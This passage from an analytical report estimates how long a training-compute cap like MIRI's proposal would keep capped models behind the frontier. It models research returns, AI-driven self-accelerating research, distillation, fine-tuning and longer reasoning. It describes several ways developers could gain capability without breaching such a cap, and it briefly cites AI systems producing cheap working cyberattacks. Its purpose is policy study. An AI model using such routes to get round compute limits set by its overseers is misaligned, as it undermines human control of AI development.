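If research slows to half its pace, measured in orders of magnitude, a cap holds twice as long. Halving a pace of 10× a year in these terms gives about 3.2× a year, since two years at 3.2× multiply to 10×. A run capped at 10^24 FLOP would then take 5.4 years, instead of 2.7, to match a new run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Freezing the number of chips, which cut yearly progress by about 60% in the previous section's example, would extend that time to nearly seven years. Research at twice the pace would shorten it to 1.3 years (own arithmetic).

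A slowdown extends the life of the cap less if it comes late. If progress runs at 10× a year for one year and then slows to half an order of magnitude a year, developers gain one of the 2.7 orders of magnitude they need in the first year, and the cap holds for 4.4 years in total (own arithmetic).

These examples swap one constant rate for another. In practice, progress would probably slow gradually if research stopped getting more money, people and chips, and it could speed up if AI systems took over more of the research.

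### Research with frozen inputs

The previous section's model of research follows one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. If research effort stops growing, it reduces to

yearly improvement in A = g × A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, which starts at 1 when the freeze begins. The initial rate g is the natural logarithm of the annual efficiency multiplier, so it is 1.10 for 3× a year and 2.30 for 10×. The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of g / A^β. With β at 0.5, methods 100 times more efficient than today's would improve at a tenth of today's rate.

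The equation is easiest to solve by following A^β instead of A. By the chain rule, A^β grows each year by βA^(β−1) × gA^(1−β). The powers of A cancel and leave βg, so A^β rises in a straight line:

A^β = 1 + βgt

A capped run draws level when A equals the gap, G, which gives

holding time = (G^β − 1) / (βg)

As β approaches zero, this becomes ln G / g, the formula for a constant multiplier. The table gives my calculations of the holding time in years for a gap of 500.

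| β | Initial rate 3× a year | Initial rate 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 (progress feeds on itself) | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 0 (constant rate) | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.2 | 11 | 5.4 |
| 0.5 | 39 | 19 |

A β of 0.5 makes the cap hold about seven times as long as a constant rate does. A negative β shortens that time, but the effect is milder because the cap would fail within a few years even at a constant rate. A negative β also can't persist, because efficiency would eventually become infinite. With β at −0.2 and an initial rate of 10× a year, that would happen after 2.2 years (own arithmetic), so something would have to limit progress before then.

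### How quickly do new ideas become harder to find?

Algorithms have improved at a fairly steady exponential rate, but research inputs were growing very fast at the same time. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that staff at the leading laboratories and the chips available for experiments both roughly tripled each year. Needing that much growth in inputs to keep progress steady implies strong diminishing returns, rather than the β of zero that the steady rate alone would suggest.

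In the model, progress stays steady only when β × g = λ × n, where n is the growth rate of research effort, also in natural logarithms. As before, λ is the effect of extra effort, which is 1 if doubling the effort doubles the speed of progress, and lower if people working in parallel duplicate one another's work. If research effort triples each year and λ is 1, steady progress of 3× a year implies a β of 1, and 10× a year implies 0.48. If λ is 0.5, each β is half as large (own arithmetic).

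A slow measured rate therefore implies a large β, so the two shouldn't be chosen separately. The next table gives the years until a capped run closes a 500-fold gap, for matched pairs of the two (my own arithmetic).

| Research inputs under the cap | 3× a year | 10× | 20× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep tripling each year | 5.7 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Grow half as fast, λ = 1 | 10.1 | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| Frozen, λ = 0.5 | 39 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
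| Frozen, λ = 1 | 454 | 17 | 8.0 |

The 454-year figure means that progress would nearly stall if researchers needed three times the effort each year just to sustain the 3× rate, and it is not a forecast. If progress starts at 10× a year, the cap would hold for 6 to 17 years under a complete freeze. With λ at 1, the rate would fall from 10× to 3× after one year and to about 1.4× after five. Halving the growth of inputs adds far fewer years than a freeze, and fewer than the simple doubling rule suggests, because progress takes time to slow down.

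Published studies mostly estimate the ratio λ/β, known as the returns to research. A ratio of 1 means that doubling cumulative research effort doubles efficiency. Tadepalli collects several estimates, including Ho and Whitfill's for language models and computer vision. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho studied other kinds of software in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). The last column shows the β implied by each ratio, assuming λ is 1 (own arithmetic).

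| Field | Returns to research, λ/β | Implied β |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 (1.07 to 3.21) | 0.53 (0.31 to 0.93) |
| Computer vision | 1.26 (0.73 to 2.09) | 0.79 (0.48 to 1.37) |
| Computer chess | 0.825 | 1.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.46 to 3.67 | 0.27 to 2.2 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 1.28 to 6.90 | 0.14 to 0.78 |
| Linear programming | 0.25 to 3.10 | 0.32 to 4.1 |

None of these estimates supports a β of zero or less as long as people do the research. The central figure for language models is 0.53, close to the 0.48 that follows from progress of 10× a year. If λ is nearer 0.5, a β of about 0.25 fits.

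The true β could lie on either side of that range. According to Epoch AI, older studies assumed algorithmic progress of only 3× a year, so they probably underestimated the returns to research and overestimated β. But they also credited researchers with gains that came from larger training runs, which has the opposite effect. Evidence from chess also suggests that β could be higher. Researchers often estimate returns by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of inputs, as the calculation above in effect does, and *Estimating Idea Production* finds that this method probably overstates returns in chess substantially.

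Since a cap on training runs alone would not freeze research inputs, the lower rows of the holding-time table describe a cap combined with limits on chips and staff. Reducing those inputs would make the cap hold even longer. In the previous section, losing nine researchers in ten removed 79% of research effort. A ban that had the same effect would raise the holding time at 10× to between 14 and 80 years (own arithmetic). This is the strongest numerical argument for the research half of MIRI's proposal, provided that governments could enforce it.

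### What if progress depends only on compute?

Whitfill and colleagues reach a more extreme conclusion about holding inputs fixed. They forecast METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025, this horizon doubled about every seven months, while OpenAI's research and training compute also grew at a steady exponential rate.

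Their model assumes that the time horizon depends on effective compute, that experiment compute is the only input that limits algorithmic progress, and that training and experiments each take a constant share of a company's compute. Under these assumptions, growth in the time horizon is proportional to growth in compute. If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon, and if compute stops growing, progress eventually stops.

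The researchers applied this to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI systems would then reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. They would reach 80% seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after compute growth slows.

These results assume that the time horizon keeps rising with training compute along a straight line on logarithmic scales. In the two families of models the researchers tested, the time horizon levelled off somewhat at the highest levels of compute. Training the larger models on too little text for their size may explain part of this. When the researchers allowed for a curve, the delay in reaching week-long tasks grew from two years to seven.

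The model assumes that training and experiment compute grow together, but a cap fixes only training compute. In the model, progress can continue as long as experiment compute keeps growing. With returns to research of 0.95, the value the researchers use for OpenAI, fixing training compute removes about half of the growth in the time horizon. If experiment compute kept growing 4× a year, the time horizon at the cap would double about every 14 months instead of every seven. A capped run would match today's largest in 4.7 years (own arithmetic), which is within the simple formula's range for 3× to 10× a year.

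*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, predicts a gentler effect, with limits on compute slowing growth "somewhat" and companies partly compensating by investing more in algorithms. It also predicts substantial automation of AI research once AI systems can handle tasks of tens of hours, which would speed progress up again. Whitfill and colleagues deliberately exclude that possibility by assuming in their main model that extra research labour, human or artificial, adds nothing. When they include human staff as an input, halving compute growth slows the growth of the time horizon by 45% instead of 50%.

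### Can more labour make up for fewer experiments?

The answer matters most if governments hold the number of chips fixed while AI systems supply more and more research labour. Whitfill and Wu show that this labour can then drive runaway progress only if it can readily replace compute (an elasticity of substitution of at least 1). Below 1, the shortage of experiments limits how far research effort can grow. Runaway progress would then require new ideas to become easier to find as methods improve, even with constant human effort (a negative β), which they consider fairly implausible.

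The ceiling could be low. If the elasticity is 0.5 and compute has a third of the weight in research, roughly its weight in Whitfill and colleagues' version for OpenAI, unlimited AI labour with a fixed amount of experiment compute would at most triple research effort. With λ at 1 and an initial rate of 10×, the cap would then hold for at least 5.6 years instead of 17 (own arithmetic). At an elasticity of zero, extra labour would not shorten the holding time.

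Whitfill and Wu give two estimates, 2.58 and about zero, which fall on opposite sides of 1. They say their data are better for the higher one, which counts total research compute. But if that version were right, adding the size of training runs to the calculation shouldn't change the result, and it lowers the estimate to about zero.

Their further checks weaken the case for easy substitution. When they used only data from 2020 onwards, the higher estimate fell to 1.49, with an error margin wide enough to include 1. When they calculated compute prices differently, it fell to 0.89. They describe all their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the important threshold of 1. The lower estimate stayed near or below zero throughout. The data cover only four companies, so this is weak evidence, but it supports a compute bottleneck more than the headline figure of 2.58 suggests.

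### When does AI research sustain its own acceleration?

Better methods produce more capable models, which can help find still better methods. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the conditions under which this loop would keep accelerating progress without growth in staff or compute. In the holding-time formula, such a loop corresponds to a negative β.

They measure capability in points on Epoch AI's capability index. Multiplying effective compute by ten raises a model's score by about 15 points, or 6.5 points for each unit of its natural logarithm. They set the returns to research at 1, because algorithms improved 3× a year while research inputs also roughly tripled. The acceleration sustains itself if

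returns to research × extra research effort per point × 6.5 > 1

With returns of 1, each point must therefore add at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort.

Cunningham and colleagues compared two Anthropic models to see how close AI is to this threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not established that AI made engineers any faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the acceleration was not self-sustaining over this period, although the gain per point has probably been rising.

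That conclusion depends on algorithms improving 3× a year. If they improve 10× a year and research inputs still triple, the returns to research are 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% (own arithmetic), so the observed 9% would be enough. If human staff and compute are frozen, λ is 1 and this feedback is included, the cap would hold for 29 years at 3× but 2.1 years at 10× (own arithmetic).

The fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a doubling over 16 points would be about 4% per point (own arithmetic), which is below both thresholds. Research needs experiments as well as labour, so it speeds up less than engineers' productivity does. The evidence so far leans against self-sustaining acceleration, but not by much if the 10× rate is right.

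Tadepalli's model gives a similarly close result. In it, research accelerates only if AI systems both take over more kinds of research task and become cheaper to run. If they only become cheaper, the tasks that still need people hold research back. If they only take over more tasks, a fixed number of chips has to cover more work. His central estimates put the returns at 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for running costs, and both must exceed 1. Both exceeded 1 in 49% of his simulations, though he warns that this share is not a probability. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so it may make acceleration look easier than it is.

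### What do the laboratories report?

The laboratories' own figures suggest that AI's role in research grew quickly during 2026. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In April 2026, its model Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months.

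Anthropic also sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each. According to Tadepalli, it published only the totals, so outsiders can't check which tasks AI has automated.

None of these figures measures how much faster researchers are finding better methods. More code need not lead to more discoveries, and the figure for OpenAI's growing use of coding systems measures spending. If research inputs are growing that much faster, the returns to research may also be lower than the calculation above assumes, which would raise the threshold for acceleration.

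METR tested discovery more directly by having AI agents try to speed up the training of a small GPT-2 model, the task in the NanoGPT contest. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Human contestants cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and their returns diminished much more slowly. This fits the idea that current agents quickly use up the easy discoveries. The agents' results come from a single run on one small task, though, and newer systems may do better.

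AI may also speed up some parts of research much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where results are easy to check, such as code that makes chips work more efficiently. If that code already runs a chip at half its maximum speed, perfect code could only double the speed. Like FlashAttention, more efficient code would not weaken a cap on FLOP.

Ho, writing for Epoch AI, thinks compute bottlenecks will probably prevent the most extreme acceleration, but gives about a 15% chance to something like five orders of magnitude of progress in a year once AI has automated AI research. At that rate, a capped run would close a 500-fold gap in about six and a half months (own arithmetic).

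### How would a cap change the feedback loop?

Cunningham and colleagues' loop depends on each improvement in methods producing a better AI researcher. Under a cap set below the frontier, this doesn't happen at first, because every new model is weaker than the best models trained before the cap, which MIRI's draft lets people keep using. The most capable AI researcher available stays about the same until models trained under the cap catch up.

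Existing AI systems could still give research a one-time speedup, which would increase g without making β negative. If they doubled research effort while everything else stayed frozen, the holding time at 10× would fall from 6–17 years to 4–8 years (own arithmetic). Today's measured rate already includes some of this help, so the further gain could be smaller. Better methods could also produce models that match the old ones but need less compute to run, so the same chips could run more AI researchers. In Tadepalli's model, cheaper AI labour alone can't sustain an acceleration while people still have to do some of the tasks.

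The full loop could start once capped runs overtake the old models, but it would then have less time to make a difference. The placeholder capability needs 10^28 FLOP with today's methods. If algorithms improve at a constant 10× a year, a capped run reaches it after 4.0 years, including 2.7 years to catch up with the old models. If β changed to −0.2 once capped runs caught up, the capability would arrive after 3.7 years (own arithmetic). The acceleration would save more time for capabilities much further away.

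The one-time increase from existing models is therefore the more immediate threat to the cap. A government could try to prevent it by banning the use of those models for AI research, as well as limiting the research people may do. The ban would be hard to enforce, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, and a request for help with AI research can look much like an ordinary programming request.

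## What can developers gain without new algorithms or larger runs?

All the holding times so far come from a yearly rate of progress. Some improvements instead shrink the gap once and leave the rate unchanged. To include one, subtract it from the gap before dividing by the rate:

holding time = (log gap − log one-off gain) / log efficiency multiplier

A tenfold one-off gain cuts the 500-fold gap between MIRI's cap and a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP to 50-fold. If algorithms improve 3× a year, the cap then holds for 3.6 years instead of 5.7. The table, calculated for this report, shows how many years the cap holds at other gains and rates.

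| One-off gain | 3× a year | 10× | 20× |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 3× | 4.7 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 10× | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 30× | 2.6 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

A tenfold gain has the same effect as raising the cap tenfold. With a cap of 10^26 FLOP, where the gap is only fivefold, it would end the holding time at once. If the gap is about 500-fold and algorithms improve 3× a year, a tenfold gain lets capped runs close the gap after 3.6 years, whether developers make it on the first day or in the third year. The date of the gain matters only if it comes later than that.

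Every algorithmic improvement, including the transformer, happens once, and a yearly rate of progress combines many of them. A gain should therefore be subtracted from the gap separately only if the rate leaves it out. The gains most likely to be left out come from techniques that developers already know and that need little or no training compute. Restrictions on new research would not remove these techniques.

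### Learning from a larger model

In distillation, developers train a small model, the student, on the output of a larger one, the teacher. The teacher can supply a probability for every possible next word, while ordinary text shows only which word came next. After "the beginning of a beautiful", for example, Google's 2018 model BERT gives high probabilities to "day" and "life" and small but sensible ones to many other words.

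Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) trained a student model from BERT in this way in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*. The student has 66 million parameters, compared with BERT's 110 million. It runs 60% faster and keeps 97% of BERT's score on a set of nine language tests.

Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* adds that DistilBERT took only 3% of the compute used to train BERT, but the 3% probably refers to RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT. Sanh and colleagues trained DistilBERT on eight chips for about 90 hours, and they compare this only with RoBERTa's training, which took 1,024 similar chips for a day. The ratio between those two is 2.9% (own arithmetic). DistilBERT also started with half of BERT's layers. Without them it lost 3.7 points on the tests, more than the 3.0 it lost without BERT's output probabilities. A developer who can only send questions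 to a closed model can't copy its layers, and usually sees only the text it produces, not the probabilities.

Newer evidence suggests a smaller saving. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tentatively concludes that distillation can save several-fold in compute across a broad range of tests, but probably less than tenfold. The saving can be far larger on a single test. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller Qwen models, these students needed orders of magnitude less pre-training compute to reach a given score in mathematics, but only several times less in graduate-level science. Smaller students also scored lower on the science test. R1 scored 71.5%, a student with 32 billion parameters 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion 33.8%. According to the newsletter, it would be surprising if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities, so distillation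 alone is unlikely to close a 500-fold gap.

Distillation takes very little compute. The student models distilled from R1 were trained on about 4 billion tokens of text. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on that much text once takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, less than 1% of the post-training limit in MIRI's draft (own arithmetic).

When a teacher model generates training text for a student model, only the student's training clearly counts towards a cap. MIRI's draft seems to leave out the compute used to generate the text, because generating it doesn't change the teacher's parameters. According to Epoch AI, the EU's AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, while President Biden's executive order on AI, no longer in force, did not.

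Counting the compute a teacher model uses to generate text would make little difference to simple distillation. If generating text takes two operations per parameter per token, a teacher the size of R1 could write 100 billion tokens with about 7 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.7% of the cap. Counting the teacher's training too would put any student of R1 over the cap, because R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train (own arithmetic). Inspectors would then have to prove where a developer's text came from. Some researchers look for words and phrases that a particular model overuses, but Epoch AI is unsure how much weight such evidence deserves.

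### A fast first stage and a slower second one

Developers can still train new models on the outputs of models built before the cap, a method called distillation, so capped runs may approach the old frontier quickly. Once they reach it, there is no larger model to distill from. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) point out in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* that distillation can improve small models but not the largest ones. Epoch AI makes the same point about compute. If the largest existing model was trained with 10^25 FLOP, distillation can reproduce its abilities with less compute, but it can't take a new run of 10^25 FLOP beyond them.

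The next table shows the effect of a slower second stage. Under its assumptions, a run capped at 10^24 FLOP gains 10× a year until it matches a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which takes 2.7 years. In the second stage, the capped run improves at a different rate until it reaches the placeholder capability, which needs 10^28 FLOP with today's methods. Like capped developers in the second stage, uncapped developers have no larger teacher model, so their methods improve at the second-stage rate from the start, while their largest runs grow 5× a year (own arithmetic).

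| Second-stage rate | Years to the capability | Delay caused by the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 10× | 4.0 | 3.2 years |
| 6× | 4.4 | 3.5 years |
| 3× | 5.4 | 4.3 years |
| 2× | 7.0 | 5.7 years |

Even this may be too fast, because it assumes developers keep everything they gained from the teacher after passing the old frontier. Suppose instead that other methods improve 6× a year throughout and that distillation adds a fivefold gain that works only below the old frontier. A capped run then matches the old frontier after 2.6 years instead of 3.5. The other methods would be only 100 times more efficient by then, a factor of five short of what the run would need without a teacher. Capped models would stay at the old frontier for about eleven months while those methods caught up, and would reach the placeholder capability after 5.1 years, the same as without distillation (own arithmetic).

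If that is right, distillation is a serious problem for a cap meant to keep every new model below today's best. It matters much less for MIRI's main aim of preventing superintelligence.

### Can old models teach new abilities?

Besides supplying answers for a new model to copy, an old model can write problems, tests and whole practice environments in which the new model learns by trial and reward. The new model can then find solutions the old one would not have found. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese company Moonshot had models generate such environments for Kimi K2, including tools, tasks and rules for grading the results.

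Training models on their own output works best when a computer can check the answers. In one experiment that Davidson and colleagues describe, language models wrote programming puzzles and solutions, a program discarded the solutions that failed, and the models trained on the rest. The smallest model gained more than it would have from 22 times as much training compute, though large gains were easier because it had no earlier training aimed at programming. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by rewarding correct answers, which raised its score on a difficult mathematics competition from 10% to 71% and used about a fifth as much compute as its pre-training.

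Developers can also train a model on its own answers. They run it for a long time on each problem, train it to produce the resulting answers quickly, and repeat. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* calls this iterated distillation and amplification, and suggests that it could become a form of recursive self-improvement. A cap on training FLOP would count the compute used to train on the answers but not the compute used to generate them.

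This is a good reason to doubt that progress must slow sharply at the old frontier, at least in mathematics and programming, but it is less convincing for tasks that are hard to grade. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) found that reasoning gave almost no benefit on a test of creative writing and a test of guessing where a photograph was taken. The second-stage rate may therefore stay near 10× a year for programming and fall well below that for other work, though nobody has measured either rate.

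### Tools, prompts and fine-tuning

Distillation is one of many techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. Davidson and colleagues reviewed results published up to 2023 and calculated how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement as each technique. According to Epoch AI's summary, the improvement was usually equivalent to increasing training compute by 5× to 30×. The table gives some examples from the review.

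| Technique | Equivalent increase in training compute | Extra training compute | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20× | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | More than 9× | None | 10× |
| Training a second model to pick the best of 100 answers | More than 26× | 0.05% | 200× |
| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger one's explanations | About 10× | 2.5% | Unchanged |

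Davidson and colleagues suspect that combining several techniques yields much less than the product of their separate gains. For the first three gains, that product is 4,680× (own arithmetic), more than nine times what is needed to close a 500-fold gap, but the gains come from different tests. Davidson and colleagues also warn that researchers tend to publish the tests on which their technique does best. Some of the techniques leave little room for improvement. For example, once a model generates many answers and submits the most common one, there may not be a much better way to choose.

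Developers have already made most of these gains. They now use tools, step-by-step reasoning and fine-tuning, so a capped developer can't gain the same factor again relative to today's methods. New techniques of this kind will presumably appear, but they often help larger models more, which would favour the larger old models over the capped ones.

Prompts need no training compute, so a cap on training FLOP doesn't restrict them. The same is true of most scaffolding, the software that breaks a task into steps and passes them to a model. Fine-tuning does count toward the cap, but it typically uses less than 1% of the original training compute. MIRI's limit on post-training would still prevent some of it. For a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the limit is only 0.02% of the original compute, less than any of the three fine-tuning techniques in the table used. For a model trained with 5 × 10^24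 FLOP, it is 2%, enough for two of them (own arithmetic). The techniques' shares come from small, older models, so they are only a rough guide.

An old model also starts much closer to new capabilities than a capped run does. The largest known run used a twentieth of the compute that the placeholder capability requires. If new tools and scaffolding improved that model's performance on the relevant tasks as much as a 20-fold increase in training compute would, it would reach the capability without further training, and the cap would not delay the capability.

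### Reasoning training and longer thinking

OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, in 2024. To measure the gain from reasoning, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI fitted a curve to the test scores and pre-training compute of earlier GPT models and used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed to match o1. On a graduate-level science test, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much. Across several tests and models, including two versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, the gain ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central estimate of about 10×.

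The capability scale in the Rosetta Stone paper, by Ho and colleagues, allows a check on a wider set of tests. It puts GPT-4o at 1.77 and o1 at 2.28, a difference equivalent to a 21-fold increase in compute at the paper's average value of k. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 1.97 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its longest thinking time, is at 2.22, which is equivalent to a 4-fold increase (own arithmetic). The first figure is above ten and the second is below it.

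Part of the gain comes from training and part from longer reasoning when the model is used. Epoch AI found a roughly even split for Claude, so each part contributes about a threefold gain. A cap on training FLOP counts the extra training compute but not the compute spent on longer reasoning during use. The reasoning models in the study probably took less than 20% more training compute than their predecessors. R1-Zero's reasoning training alone took roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP (own arithmetic), seven times what MIRI's draft allows for post-training.

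Letting a model think longer uses no training compute, and *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* warns that this could undermine rules based on training compute. But replacing training compute this way takes much more compute each time the model is used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 10 to 20 times as much text when it used extended thinking, for a gain equivalent to about three times as much training compute. AlphaCode, a programming system that Davidson and colleagues examined, needed less extra compute for a given gain. With a thousand times as many attempts at each problem, a small version outperformed one that had taken 100 times as much compute to train. If these ratios held at any scale, closing a 500-fold gap would multiply the compute needed for each use by about 11,000 at AlphaCode's ratio and by about 2 million at Claude's (own arithmetic).

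Spending many times more on a single important task may be affordable. Scher cites a study in which AI systems developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. At a thousand times that cost, an attack would cost $24,000 (own arithmetic), which a criminal group could pay. A company with millions of customers could not multiply its costs this way.

### What do the yearly rates already include?

The usual 3× figure leaves out post-training. The 10× to 20× range for catch-up progress is based on the scores of finished models, which already reflect most of the techniques above.

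| Source of the gain | Does its compute count towards a training cap? | In the 3× rate? | In the 10× to 20× range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | The student's training does; the teacher's usually doesn't | Probably very little | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reasoning training | Yes | No | Mostly |
| Longer thinking | No | No | Yes, up to the settings used in the tests |
| Tools and scaffolding | No, apart from any fine-tuning | No | Only where the tests allow them |

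The faster estimates of algorithmic progress already include gains from thinking time, because Scher used each reasoning model's score at its highest setting, and Ho and colleagues also list models such as GPT-5 and o3 at high settings. Starting from 10× a year and then subtracting a tenfold gain for reasoning would count that gain twice, and cut the estimate of how long the cap would hold from 2.7 years to 1.7.

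With the 3× rate, subtracting the gain from reasoning training can be correct, depending on the target model. GPT-4.5 took about 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train and had no reasoning training. At 3× a year, a capped run would need 3.8 years to match it, or 1.7 years after subtracting a tenfold gain for reasoning training (own arithmetic). Grok 4 already had reasoning training, so using the same technique in a capped run would not shorten the time needed to match it.

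Post-training gains can also be expressed as a yearly rate. Anthropic once estimated informally that post-training improves efficiency 3× a year, though Epoch AI notes that the company gave no reasoning. Multiplying this by 3× for pre-training gives 9× a year (own arithmetic), close to Ho's overall guess of 10×. The combined rate already includes the gains from individual techniques, so subtracting them separately would count them twice.

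The measured rates leave out gains from letting a model think for longer than it did in the tests. Longer thinking doesn't help a capped model match an old one, since the old model could also think for longer, but it can help someone who only wants a particular task done. At the exchange rates for Claude and AlphaCode, a hundred times as much thinking would be equivalent to 7 to 22 times as much training compute. If algorithms improve 10× a year, that would bring the task within reach of a capped model 10 to 16 months sooner (own arithmetic).
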